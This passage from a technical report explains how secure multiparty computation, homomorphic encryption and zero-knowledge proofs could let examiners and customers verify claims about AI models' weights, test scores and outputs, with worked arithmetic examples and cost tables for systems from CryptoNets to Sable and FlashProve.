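### Why comparisons cost more than multiplications

A neural network alternates weighted sums, which need only additions and multiplications, with simple non-linear steps. The most common in image models is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This takes an ordinary processor almost no work, but it takes much more work on shares because neither side can tell whether a number is negative.

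In arithmetic that wraps at 101, numbers above 50 stand for negatives. If the developer's share is 60 and the examiner's is 48, the value is 7 and ReLU should keep it. If the examiner's share is 30 instead, the value is 90, which stands for −11, and ReLU should return zero. The developer sees 60 in both cases. The sign depends on both shares and on whether their sum wraps around, and no short formula of additions and multiplications computes it.

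*CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020) turns the question into Yao's millionaires' problem and solves it by repeatedly splitting each number in half. To compare 4,732 with 4,815, the two sides compare 47 with 48, and 32 and 15 would matter only if those were equal. Neither side may find out where the numbers first differ, so they carry out every comparison at every level and combine the hidden answers.

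With a prepared triple, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 128 bits of messages, since each side announces two masked shares. A 32-bit ReLU takes 32,256 bits with garbled circuits, Yao's technique, in which one side encrypts a small logic circuit gate by gate and the other evaluates it blind. The halving method reduced this to 3,298 bits, at the cost of seven rounds of messages instead of two. That is still about 26 times as much traffic as the multiplication, leaving aside the cost of preparing the triple. For ResNet50, a well-known image classifier, the ReLU steps alone took 136.5 seconds and 39 GiB of traffic with garbled circuits on a fast local network, and 16.4 seconds and 5.2 GiB with the new protocol. (A GiB is about 7 per cent more than a gigabyte.)

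Rounding causes a related difficulty. The product of two scaled numbers is scaled twice, so the two sides have to divide it back down. Several earlier systems let each side divide its own share, which is fast, but the last digit may be wrong, and occasionally the whole number is. Rathee and colleagues used a slower, exact division and got results that matched the ordinary rounded model bit for bit.

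Many designers reduced the computation needed by changing the model. They replaced ReLU with squaring, or the more complicated functions in language models with simple polynomials. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems for privately running transformers, the type of network behind language models. Only 7 computed the model exactly, while 40 approximated it and 14 modified its structure. As with rounded weights, a test score would then apply to the altered model, not the original.

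### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption can replace the triple. The examiner encrypts the 5 and sends it. The developer multiplies the hidden 5 by 7, adds a random 20, and sends back the result, still encrypted. The examiner decrypts it and gets 55, and the developer keeps −20, which wraps around to 81. These two numbers are shares of 35, and neither side has learned the other's secret.

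Computing a layer's weighted sums on encrypted data requires only an encryption scheme that allows additions and multiplications by numbers the developer knows. This approach suits the sums because the traffic depends on the size of the layer's input and output, not on the number of multiplications between them. *Gazelle* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) used it for the sums and garbled circuits for the comparisons.

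Fully homomorphic encryption goes further by allowing any computation on encrypted data. Craig Gentry invented the first scheme in 2009. A developer could use it to run a whole model on encrypted questions, with one message in each direction. But the computation required grows steeply with the number of successive multiplications, and a deep network has many. CryptoNets, a 2016 system that used a limited form of this encryption, had to replace ReLU with squaring and took 297.5 seconds and 372 MB to read handwritten digits. Gazelle ran the same network in 0.03 seconds with 0.5 MB of traffic.

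In his 2021 survey, Garfinkel very roughly estimated that computing under fully homomorphic encryption was a billion times less efficient than ordinary computing, compared with a thousand times for training under MPC. The two estimates measure different things, and both were already ageing, because he had written most of the text in 2017 and his speed for homomorphic encryption (fewer than 50 multiplications per second) was from 2014. He also thought that the slowness of homomorphic encryption might ultimately not matter much, since MPC could do most of the same jobs. The gap between homomorphic and ordinary computing has since narrowed. Das and colleagues cite a 2026 review that puts private language models under approximate homomorphic encryption at roughly ten thousand times the ordinary running time.

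### Parties who follow the rules and parties who cheat

So far both sides have followed the protocol. Cryptographers call parties semi-honest if they do this but study every message for clues. A malicious party may do anything. In the multiplication above, suppose the developer announces 11 instead of 10 as its masked share of the weight. The sum then becomes 5 instead of 4. Both sides finish the calculation as before and get shares of 40, which is 8 × 5. The developer has changed its weight from 7 to 8 partway through the test, and the examiner cannot notice because 5 looks exactly as random as 4.

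A developer with a failing model could use the same trick to spoil its answers, so semi-honest protection is too weak for an inspection between rivals. Gazelle, Delphi and CrypTFlow2, the leading two-party systems of 2018 to 2020, offered only semi-honest protection.

The remedy depends on how many parties may be dishonest. If any of them might cheat, each value can carry a tag. In the SPDZ family of protocols, the tag is the value multiplied by a key that is split among the parties so that none of them knows it. If the key is 10, the weight 7 has the tag 70. A cheat who changes the 7 to an 8 must also raise the tag by 10, and can only guess that number. A guess succeeds about one time in a hundred with a limit of 101, and practically never with the much larger limits of real systems. One honest party is then enough to protect the secrets, but the tags add work to every step.

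If most of the parties are honest, redundancy provides the same protection more efficiently. *FALCON* (Wagh, Tople and colleagues, 2020) uses three servers, of which at most one may be corrupt. A secret such as 7 is split into three pieces, say 20, 30 and 58, which sum to 7 modulo 101. Each server holds two of the pieces, so no server can learn the secret alone. If one server alters a piece, it no longer matches the copy on another server, and the computation stops. A cheating server can therefore stop a test but cannot forge its result. On larger neural networks, this protection made inference about three to four times slower than in the semi-honest version of the same system.

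This arrangement fails if any two of the three servers collude, because they can pool their pieces and read everything. Wagh and colleagues proposed Facebook, Google and Microsoft as the servers for a joint service to detect images of child abuse, and relied on strict laws to deter collusion. For an AI inspection, the developer and the examiner could be two of the servers, since neither wants to give its secret to the other. They would have to agree on a third party that would not side with either.

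### What the systems of 2016 to 2022 could run

Researchers measured progress on standard image collections. MNIST contains small pictures of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand categories. The times in the table below are for one answer on a fast local network, with semi-honest parties unless otherwise noted.

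| System | Parties | Model and data | Time | Data sent | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureML (2017) | 2 | Three-layer network, MNIST | 4.9 s | – | Juvekar and colleagues |
| Gazelle (2018) | 2 | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 12.9 s | 1.2 GB | Juvekar and colleagues |
| Delphi (2020) | 2 | ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 68.8 s | 5.6 GiB | Rathee and colleagues |
| CrypTFlow2 (2020) | 2 | ResNet50, ImageNet | 546 s | 32.4 GiB | Rathee and colleagues |
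| FALCON (2020) | 3, one may cheat | VGG16, Tiny ImageNet | 12.0 s | 0.4 GB | Wagh and colleagues |

The rows use different models and machines, so they show the scale of the overhead better than they rank the systems. *Secure Medical Image Analysis with CrypTFlow* (2020) allows a closer comparison. It reports that three parties ran ResNet50 in 25.9 seconds with 6.9 GB of traffic, on machines much like those that Rathee and colleagues used for two parties. With two parties, the same task was about 21 times slower. The older three-party system could also resist cheating. *CrypTFlow* (2019) reports about 30 seconds for an ImageNet prediction with semi-honest parties and about two minutes with malicious ones, although the malicious-party version relies on trusted hardware to check that the parties follow the protocol.

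Distance between the machines also slowed the computation. Rathee and colleagues' system took 936 seconds to run ResNet50 with one machine in western Europe and the other on the American east coast. A version that avoided homomorphic encryption sent 371 GiB and took an hour.

Language models came later and were harder because their layers use softmax, GELU and layer normalisation, which involve exponentials, division and square roots as well as comparisons. In 2022, Iron became the first system to run transformers privately with protocols made for these functions. The largest model it handled had 0.34 billion weights. Google's PaLM, from the same year, had 540 billion, about 1,600 times as many.

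Private training was further behind, because every batch of examples requires both a forward and a backward calculation. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) describes SecureML, in which data owners split their data between two servers that are assumed not to collude, and the servers train on the shares. Wagh and colleagues compared systems on a three-layer network with about 118,000 weights and the MNIST digits. SecureML's two-party version needed 81.7 hours on a local network and an estimated 4,336 hours, or six months, over long distances. Their own three-server system took about ten minutes locally, or 34 minutes with protection against a cheating server.

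Wagh and colleagues timed a single training step for image classifiers of up to 138 million weights and estimated from it that full training would take from a few weeks to hundreds of weeks. *QUOTIENT* (2019) shows that training with very coarse numbers, as engineers do for small devices, also saves time. This made two-party training over long distances more than 50 times faster than the best earlier method, and the accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary training on four of five datasets.

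These results suit hospitals that want to train a modest model on their pooled records. To check claim B, that a developer trained a model on the declared data, an examiner could in theory join the whole training run as one of the parties. At Garfinkel's thousandfold overhead, a run that normally takes three months would take 250 years.

### What private inference costs in 2026

The largest privately run language model grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. Das and colleagues found that growth then stopped, while ordinary models passed a trillion weights. There are claims of larger privately run models, but under weaker conditions. One 2025–26 system handles 70 billion weights by encrypting only part of the computation, and another handles 16.4 billion but uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each word.

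Das and colleagues also used the published measurements to project the resources larger models would need. Each row of the table is based on the assumptions of the system it comes from. A pass is one run through the model and produces one token (a word or part of a word).

| Approach | 7 to 13 billion weights, measured | 70 billion, projected | 405 billion, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties and a dealer (SIGMA) | 23–38 s | 2 min | 6.4 min |
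| Three servers (PUMA) | 2.7 min | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| Two parties, no helper (BumbleBee) | 14 min | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| Homomorphic encryption, single query (NEXUS) | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

An unprotected model of 70 billion weights produces a token in tens of milliseconds, so privacy slows inference by a factor of a thousand to a hundred thousand. SIGMA's times look best partly because they exclude preparation. Its dealer must supply about 1.4 terabytes of random material for each query to a 70-billion-weight model, and delivering it takes about 20 minutes on a fast local network, ten times longer than the computation.

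Recent gains are useful but small compared with these factors. Ma and colleagues ran models between 1.24 and 1.5 times faster than SIGMA and cut the prepared material by 20 to 24 per cent. By default, their system treats the weights as public and hides only the user's input, but it can work with secret weights.

Comparing systems is difficult even for specialists. Das and colleagues judged only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems directly comparable. Of those systems, 55 assumed semi-honest parties and 4 dealt with malicious ones. Some designers have tried to avoid the overhead of encryption by scrambling the data instead, but researchers have since recovered weights and inputs from such schemes.

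### Running the secret test

For claim C, that a model answers fewer than 20 of 100 secret questions correctly, the developer would enter the weights as shares and the examiner would enter the questions and correct answers. The two sides would run the model on each question, keeping its answers in shares. They would then compare each hidden answer with the hidden correct one, add up the matches and compare the total with 20. They would need to reveal only the result of that last comparison, so the examiner would learn whether the claim holds without seeing the model's answers. Marking adds about a hundred comparisons, which take very little computation compared with running the model.

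A multiple-choice test is practical because each question needs only one pass through the model. At SIGMA's speed for 13 billion weights, 100 short questions would take about an hour and use up 42 terabytes of prepared material. Under the projection for 405 billion weights, the computing would take about 11 hours, but delivering 490 terabytes of material at the network speed that Das and colleagues assume would take nearly five days. A government could accept that for an occasional inspection. If the questions instead required written answers of 500 tokens each, the same model would need 50,000 passes and more than seven months, though reusing work from earlier tokens would shorten this. All of these figures assume that the parties follow the rules, which an inspection cannot assume.

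Some information would still leak. In most systems the examiner can see the structure of the model, such as the number and size of its layers, and the developer can see how long each question is. The examiner can easily pad the questions to equal length. The Gazelle paper notes that padding can also hide the number and size of the layers, but this requires more computing.

Only those who took part can check the outcome for themselves. A regulator, or a third state in a treaty, would have to trust the examiner. Garfinkel notes that some protocols let outsiders check the computation from a trustworthy public log, but the log is one more requirement in an already demanding procedure.

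A more basic gap is that MPC does not check its inputs. Protection against malicious parties guarantees that the computation follows the protocol once the inputs are shared, but a developer can still share the weights of a weaker model. Wagh and colleagues state a similar limit for their system, which assumes that users supply consistent shares and does not cover tampering with the training data.

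The developer would therefore have to publish a commitment to the weights before the test, and the two sides would have to check within the protocol that the shared weights match it. An ordinary hash makes this check slow because it scrambles individual bits, the kind of operation that takes the most work on shares. The two sides need to do the check only once per test, however, because they can reuse the same shares of the weights for all 100 questions.

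A match ties the score to one particular file, but it does not show that customers are getting the tested model (claim A). Running a joint computation with each customer would make replies take hours or days instead of a few seconds. To show customers that the tested file produced their answers, the developer needs a proof that it can generate alone and they can check quickly.

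## Zero-knowledge proofs that an output came from a particular model

A developer can use a SNARK, a short proof that a computation is correct, to show that an output came from a particular model. The developer makes the proof alone, and anyone can check it later without redoing the computation or exchanging messages with the developer. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, write the claim as y = f(x; w), where f is the model's structure, x the input, y the output and w the hidden weights. The proof convinces a verifier who has only x and y that the developer knows weights for which the equation is true.

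Proving only that some weights w turn the input into the output would establish little, because a developer can find weights that turn almost any input into almost any output. The proof must also show that w matches a commitment that the developer published earlier. Because proofs work on whole numbers, the developer rounds the weights, and the commitment normally covers the rounded weights. The developer then turns each layer into equations and proves that they hold, and the customer verifies the proof.

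### From a layer to a set of equations

Kang and colleagues store each weight as an 8-bit whole number q. Many weights in a layer share an offset z and a scale s, and q stands for the weight (q − z)s. With an offset of 128 and a scale of 0.01, for example, 200 stands for 0.72. Since the scale is a fraction, they replace it with a ratio of two whole numbers, here 1/100, and accept a slight loss of accuracy.

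The developer then writes every step of the model's calculation into a grid. The grid below covers a single artificial neuron with weights 3 and −2 and inputs 5 and 4. Arithmetic wraps around at 101, so −2 appears as 99 and −8 as 93.

| Row | a | b | c | Rule for the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (weight) | 5 (input) | 15 | a × b = c |
| 2 | 99 (weight) | 4 (input) | 93 | a × b = c |
| 3 | 15 | 93 | 7 | a + b = c |
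| 4 | 7 | 7 (output) | – | (a, b) is in the ReLU table |

Each arithmetic rule is an equation such as q(ab − c) = 0, where q is here a switch, set to 1 in rows that multiply and 0 elsewhere. Copying rules force the 15 in row 3 to be the same number as the 15 in row 1. Without them, a developer could fill the grid with sums that are individually correct but unrelated. The developer also hashes the weights inside the grid, using more equations, to tie the grid to the commitment. Kang and colleagues chose Poseidon, a hash function that needs relatively few equations, but hashing the weights still took about as long as proving the model's own calculation.

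Row 4 applies ReLU, which compares a number with zero. Such comparisons slowed secure multiparty computation because neither side could see the number. A prover knows every number in the grid, so it can write down the answer and show that the pair (7, 7) appears in a table of correct pairs. At a limit of 101, that table has 101 rows, from (−50, 0) to (50, 50). Smoother functions, such as the exponentials in language models, work the same way with bigger tables. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models from the company MoonMath.ai, uses a single table of 67 million rows.

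One way to check many lookups together, called LogUp, starts with the prover stating how often it used each row. Suppose it looked up the values 2, 2 and 3 in a table that runs from 1 to 4. The verifier picks a random number α, and the proof then has to show that

1/(α − 2) + 1/(α − 2) + 1/(α − 3) = 2/(α − 2) + 1/(α − 3).

The left side adds the lookups, and the right side adds the table rows, weighted by the stated counts. A forged value of 5 would put 1/(α − 5) on the left with nothing on the right to match it. In arithmetic that wraps at a prime p, however, adding p copies of any number gives zero, so a forged value could go undetected if the prover used it exactly p times. Solberg's p is about 2 billion, and one long request to a 32-billion-weight model needs about 700 billion lookups, so he splits them into batches smaller than p.

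Wrapping also lets a prover cheat at division, which it needs whenever it scales a number back down. The prover supplies a quotient and a remainder, and the equations check that the divisor times the quotient, plus the remainder, equals the original number. To divide 50 by 4, it should supply 12 and 2, because 4 × 12 + 2 = 50. But 4 × 37 + 3 = 151, which wraps to 50 at 101, so a dishonest prover could pass off 37 as the quotient. A further rule that the quotient may not exceed 24 prevents this by keeping the sum below 101. Solberg puts such bounds on every equation in his system, and tested it with forgeries that would pass if a bound were missing.

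### Why checking can cost less than computing

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A test named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds checks a claimed product without redoing the multiplication. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a prover claims it is C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

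The verifier picks a vector r, multiplies B by r, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with C times r. With r = (1, 1), B times r is (11, 15) and A times that is (41, 93), but C times r is (41, 94), so the verifier detects the error. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the verifier misses the error.

C is wrong only in its bottom right corner, where it is too large by 1, so the two results always differ by the second entry of r. If the verifier chooses the entries of r at random modulo a prime p, the test misses the error only when that second entry is 0, which has probability 1/p. For any incorrect C, the probability that the test misses every error is at most 1/p. The test reduces the work by more as the matrices grow. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the test takes three matrix-by-vector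 products, or about 50 million multiplications.

The verifier must choose r after the prover has fixed C. A prover who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put any values in the second column of C. In an interactive proof, the verifier waits for the prover's commitment before sending r. A SNARK has no such exchange, so both sides calculate r by hashing the commitments, which is called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. Any change to C then changes r.

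In Freivalds' test, the verifier has to read A and B, which is a drawback for a developer with secrets. Many proof systems therefore use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, which works on committed numbers. Suppose a prover has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that they add up to 10. The formula f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y produces the four numbers when x and y are 0 or 1. The prover adds the formula's values at y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the resulting line, 4 + 2x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10. She then picks a random x, say 7, where the line equals 18. The prover sends the line for that x, 10 − 2y, and she checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 10 and 8, add up to 18. She picks a random y, say 3, where this line equals 4. The prover then opens the commitment at that one point to show that f(7, 3) is 4.

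A prover who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a different first line, such as 5 + x, which gives 12 at x = 7 instead of 18. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random choice of x almost always leaves the dishonest prover with another false claim, until the opened commitment shows that the last one is false. Summing four numbers takes two rounds, and summing a billion takes thirty. Each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum, so the same procedure covers matrix multiplication. The lines leak a little information about the numbers, so a zero-knowledge version hides the lines with random masks.

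### The systems built by 2022

SafetyNets (2017) used an interactive proof to check that an untrusted cloud had run a neural network correctly. It hid neither the weights nor the inputs, so it suited a client who already had the model and was only renting the computer. vCNN (2020), ZEN (2021) and zkCNN (2021) made zero-knowledge proofs for image classifiers. vCNN and zkCNN focused on convolutions, which are matrix-like sums, while ZEN translated whole networks into equations for an older general-purpose proof system. Mystique (2021) was interactive and mainly contributed a way to convert between ordinary arithmetic, which suits the weighted sums, and bit-by-bit logic, which suits the comparisons.

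Kang and colleagues point out that earlier zero-knowledge systems handled only small pictures, of handwritten digits or from the CIFAR-10 collection. In October 2022, they published the first proofs for ImageNet's larger photographs, using MobileNet v2, an image classifier designed for phones, with roughly two million weights. They used halo2, an existing general-purpose software package, and reduced the computation by sharing lookup tables between layers. The proofs kept both the weights and the picture hidden.

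| Version of MobileNet v2 | Right answer among its top five | One-off setup | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, 96-pixel images | 59.1% | 94 s | 163 s | 6.5 kB | 0.7 s |
| Medium, 224-pixel images | 75.7% | 938 s | 1,531 s | 7.6 kB | 6.3 s |
| Largest, 192-pixel images | 79.2% | 1,341 s | 2,458 s | 6.0 kB | 10.3 s |

These times exclude hashing the weights, which took about as long again. A useful proof for the largest version would therefore have taken about 80 minutes per picture. Checking a proof took up to ten seconds, which was longer than running MobileNet on an ordinary computer. For a model this small, the proof kept the weights secret but didn't save the customer any computation.

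Kang and colleagues also estimated that, for a model like their smallest one, the earlier systems would need at least 1,597 seconds (zkCNN), 20,000 seconds (ZEN) and 172,800 seconds, or two days (vCNN). These comparisons are rough because the team could not reproduce any of the earlier systems and relied on published timings. For zkCNN, they scaled up a result for a different model.

### What a proof establishes

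Claim A is that the deployed model is the one an examiner tested. If the examiner's report and the customer's proof refer to the same commitment, the customer knows that her answer came from the tested weights. This holds only for answers that come with a proof, so a developer could prove its answers to inspectors and use a cheaper model for everyone else.

Kang and colleagues propose spot checks to deal with this. The provider answers a batch of questions without proofs, while an escrow service holds a deposit from each side and a hash of every question and answer. The customer may then demand proofs for any of the answers, and a provider who can't produce them forfeits its deposit. If the provider tampered with 1 per cent of the answers, the chance that 366 random checks all miss it is 0.99^366, or about 2.5 per cent. Kang and colleagues estimate a cost of about 17 cents a proof and $61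 in total, compared with the $1,500 that Google charged to classify a million pictures. This comparison generously assumes that a proof for Google's model would cost no more than one for the smallest MobileNet. The customer's checks also don't show what other customers received, so a regulator would need to sample from all customers' questions, using a record that the provider could not edit.

Kang and colleagues' protocol for checking a model's accuracy is a good starting point for claim C, that a model answers fewer than 20 of 100 secret questions correctly. The developer commits to the weights, and the examiner publishes a hash of the questions. The examiner then sends the questions, and the developer returns the answers with proofs. The commitment stops the developer from training the model to fail those questions, and the hash stops the examiner from swapping in harder ones. But the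 developer sees all the questions, so the examiner can't reuse them and should not send any that are hazardous in themselves. Multiparty computation keeps the questions secret from the developer, unlike a proof of inference, and this matters more here than the difference in speed.

A correct score is also only an estimate, because it comes from a sample of questions. If the examiner draws N questions at random from a large pool, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that the score differs from the model's true success rate by more than ε in a given direction is at most exp(−2Nε²). With 100 questions and a 5 per cent risk of error, ε is about 12 percentage points, so a model that answered 19 questions correctly might be able to answer 31 per cent of the pool. A margin of 5 points takes 600 questions, and a margin of 1 point takes 14,979. Kang and colleagues estimated that the proofs for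 14,979 questions would cost $2,495 with their smallest model.

A proof of inference does not show that the committed model is safe. It shows that the arithmetic is right, and a harmful answer can be the result of correct arithmetic. Some properties of a model do allow proofs of their own. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, proved that a hidden network is locally robust, meaning that no input within a small distance ε of a given input x₀ changes the predicted class:

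for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ < ε, class(x) = class(x₀).

Running the model on examples cannot establish robustness, because infinitely many inputs lie within the given distance. The system calculates upper and lower limits on every number in the network and proves that the limits hold. Generating the proof took five minutes for a network of 2.9 million weights, and checking it took ten seconds. Robustness has an exact definition, but nobody has a comparable formula for the claim that a model will not help someone make a pathogen.

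The proof also does not cover how the weights were trained, so it cannot show whether the developer used licensed books or stolen medical records. Evidence about training requires a different technique, proof-of-learning.

### Proofs for language models

Language models brought new difficulties. Ordinary AI chips round floating-point numbers after every operation, so the result can depend on the order in which the chip adds them or on how many requests it is handling at once. As Solberg notes, a single different word changes every later word in the reply, so a proof needs a whole-number version of the model in which each rounding decision has exactly one correct outcome. The provider must also serve this version to its customers.

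The other difficulty is size. For one request of 16,384 tokens to the 32-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg's grid holds about 600 billion numbers, too many to fit in the memory of the chip or its host computer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, add that AI chips are poorly suited to proofs. The chips are fastest at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs need numbers of 31 to 256 bits, so until very recently proofs did not use the chips' fastest circuits.

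zkLLM, from 2024, was an early system for proving the outputs of language models with up to 13 billion weights. According to Xia and colleagues, it took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model of that size. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, targeted the much smaller GPT-2 and needed about 22 seconds on an ordinary server.

Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, addressed a far larger model, the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3. He converted the whole model to integers, which raised its size from 680 GB to 2.5 TB, and designed proofs for each kind of operation in it. To check a product of matrices, he used an idea close to Freivalds' test, with the powers of a single random number z as the random entries. For an input of 24 tokens and a weight matrix of 7,168 by 512, the check takes fewer than 4 million multiplications instead of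 about 88 million.

Wang timed individual parts of the model, not a proof of a complete answer. The proof for that single matrix product took 204,138 seconds, nearly two and a half days, on an ordinary processor. In one layer, the attention mechanism alone, which relates each word to the others, has eleven such products. About 95 per cent of the time went on the side of the calculation that involves only the weights, which Wang intends to reuse for later inputs. Reuse is safe only if a prover cannot know z when it fixes its output, for the same reason that Freivalds' vector must come last. Even with reuse, the remainder would take about two and a half hours. The proof for each part was only 32 to 36 kB, and a verifier could check one in a third of a second.

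*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) still described such proofs as infeasible for large models. That judgement held until November, when Solberg published Sable and Anthropic released FlashProve, which its Frontier Red Team built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Most of the FlashProve figures below come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), but the single-request time comes from *Maverick* (2026). The 7-billion-weight result for zkLLM comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

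| System | Model | Tokens covered | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Weights stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | – | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 2,048 | 803 s | under 0.2 MB | – | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 1,024 | 59 s | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s | Yes |

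Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only some of its weights, about 17 billion. FlashProve's work depends mainly on that smaller number. It is also more efficient in batches: with 24 requests together, one graphics chip processes about 110 tokens a second, or one request every nine seconds. The developer first commits to the weights, which takes 39 minutes and is done once for roughly 16 million requests.

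The remaining overhead is much lower than that of secure multiparty computation, which is a thousandfold or worse. FlashProve took about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Solberg measured an overhead of 41 to 50 times for Sable, compared with his own integer version of the model, and put the cost of a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. At these rates spot checks and audits are affordable, but a provider that wanted to prove every reply would need dozens of times as many chips. According to Xia and colleagues, the vendor of another system, Attestable, reports proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, one request at a time.

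Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a few values calculated from the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a secret model completely. He therefore recommends the system for models with published weights, where an outsider may still want to know whether a provider is running the model it advertises.

Exact arithmetic also makes the model slightly worse. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7 per cent of positions in a standard text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3 per cent higher, compared with 0.7 per cent higher for a common 8-bit version. Two newer Qwen models lost at most 1.6 percentage points on a general-knowledge test and 1.7 on school mathematics. FlashProve's version chose a different token from the original at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions in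 two sets of text.

The systems also differ in what they prove. By default, FlashProve proves only that a single token is the most likely next one after a given text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose among likely words, so a provider could generate many random replies and send the one it liked best without the proof revealing it. It also does not detect when the provider has cut a reply short. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops, and derives the random choices from a number that the customer helps to set.

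Other teams have made proofs faster to produce by weakening the guarantee or dividing the work. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof of about 7 kB for each layer of a small model. Each proof commits to a hash of the layer's output, which must match the hash of the next layer's input, so many machines can work at the same time. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds and reveals only one path through the network, with the weights along it. It is fast because it relies on an observed tendency of different models to produce distinguishable values instead of proving that every step is correct.

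*Maverick*, which shares its name with Meta's model, uses Freivalds' test. The server multiplies the matrices, and the client checks the products using a small set of numbers prepared in advance. Suppose the weight matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), as above, and the client's secret vector is (1, 1). The client stores only the column totals, (4, 6). If it sends the input (5, 7), the correct answer is (19, 43), whose entries add up to 62, and the client gets the same total from 4 × 5 + 6 × 7. If the server replied (19, 44), the entries would add up to 63 and the client would detect the error. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the client stores 3.3 GB, and the server does no work beyond ordinary inference. Somebody has to read the weights to prepare the client's numbers, so the method suits published models better than secret ones.

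Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists consumer products and internal security among the possible uses of proofs of inference, and suggests that they could also help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. Such a proof could show an inspector which model a company is running, but it could not rule out that the company has a stronger model elsewhere.

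### The assumptions beneath the proofs

All of these proofs assume that a cheat has limited computing power and cannot solve certain hard problems. Kang and colleagues rely on two such problems. The first is finding two files with the same hash. The second is finding how many times a random member of a mathematical group (a set whose members combine by fixed rules) must be combined with itself to get back to the start.

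Many systems, including zkLLM, build their commitments from elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Sable and FlashProve use only hash functions, and Xia and colleagues describe this family of proofs as plausibly safe against quantum computers. Hash-based proofs are larger, so Sable's take up 141 MB, compared with less than 0.2 MB for zkLLM's.

Some older proof systems require a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret random numbers, uses them to prepare the public data for making and checking proofs, and must then destroy them. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs of false statements. The proof system behind ZEN needs a new setup for each set of equations, and therefore for each model structure. Later designs allow one setup for all models, and hash-based systems need none.

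The Fiat–Shamir heuristic introduces a weakness. If the verifier picks the random vector, a dishonest developer has only one attempt, and its chance of escaping detection is 1/p, which is very small. When the vector comes from a hash instead, the developer can keep altering its false output slightly and hashing it again in private until it finds a vector that misses the error. With p at about 2 billion, that would not take a powerful computer long. Solberg therefore draws his random numbers from a set of about 2¹²⁴ members and calculates a soundness error of about 2⁻¹⁰³. Part of that margin comes from a puzzle that adds computation to every attempt. The calculation treats the hash function's output as truly random, an assumption that is standard but unproven for any real hash function.

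A sound method can still fail if its program has a mistake. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its protocol has the required properties. The team also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean and a fast one in another language, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise an exact match between the published paper, the Lean version and the software that runs, so people still have to compare them by hand.

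The assumptions came into question on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect any proof system. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

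One of those newer standards is a digital signature method that relies entirely on hash functions. This is mildly reassuring for Sable and FlashProve, although they use different hash functions from the standard. It offers no reassurance about proofs built on elliptic curves. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard, but RSA-2048 relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so its security is little evidence about elliptic curves. If a proof system were broken, anyone able to exploit the weakness could forge new proofs. Proofs reliably dated to before the discovery would still count as evidence, and a developer could switch to another system by committing to the same weights again, without retraining the model.

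## Proof-of-learning: evidence of how a model was trained

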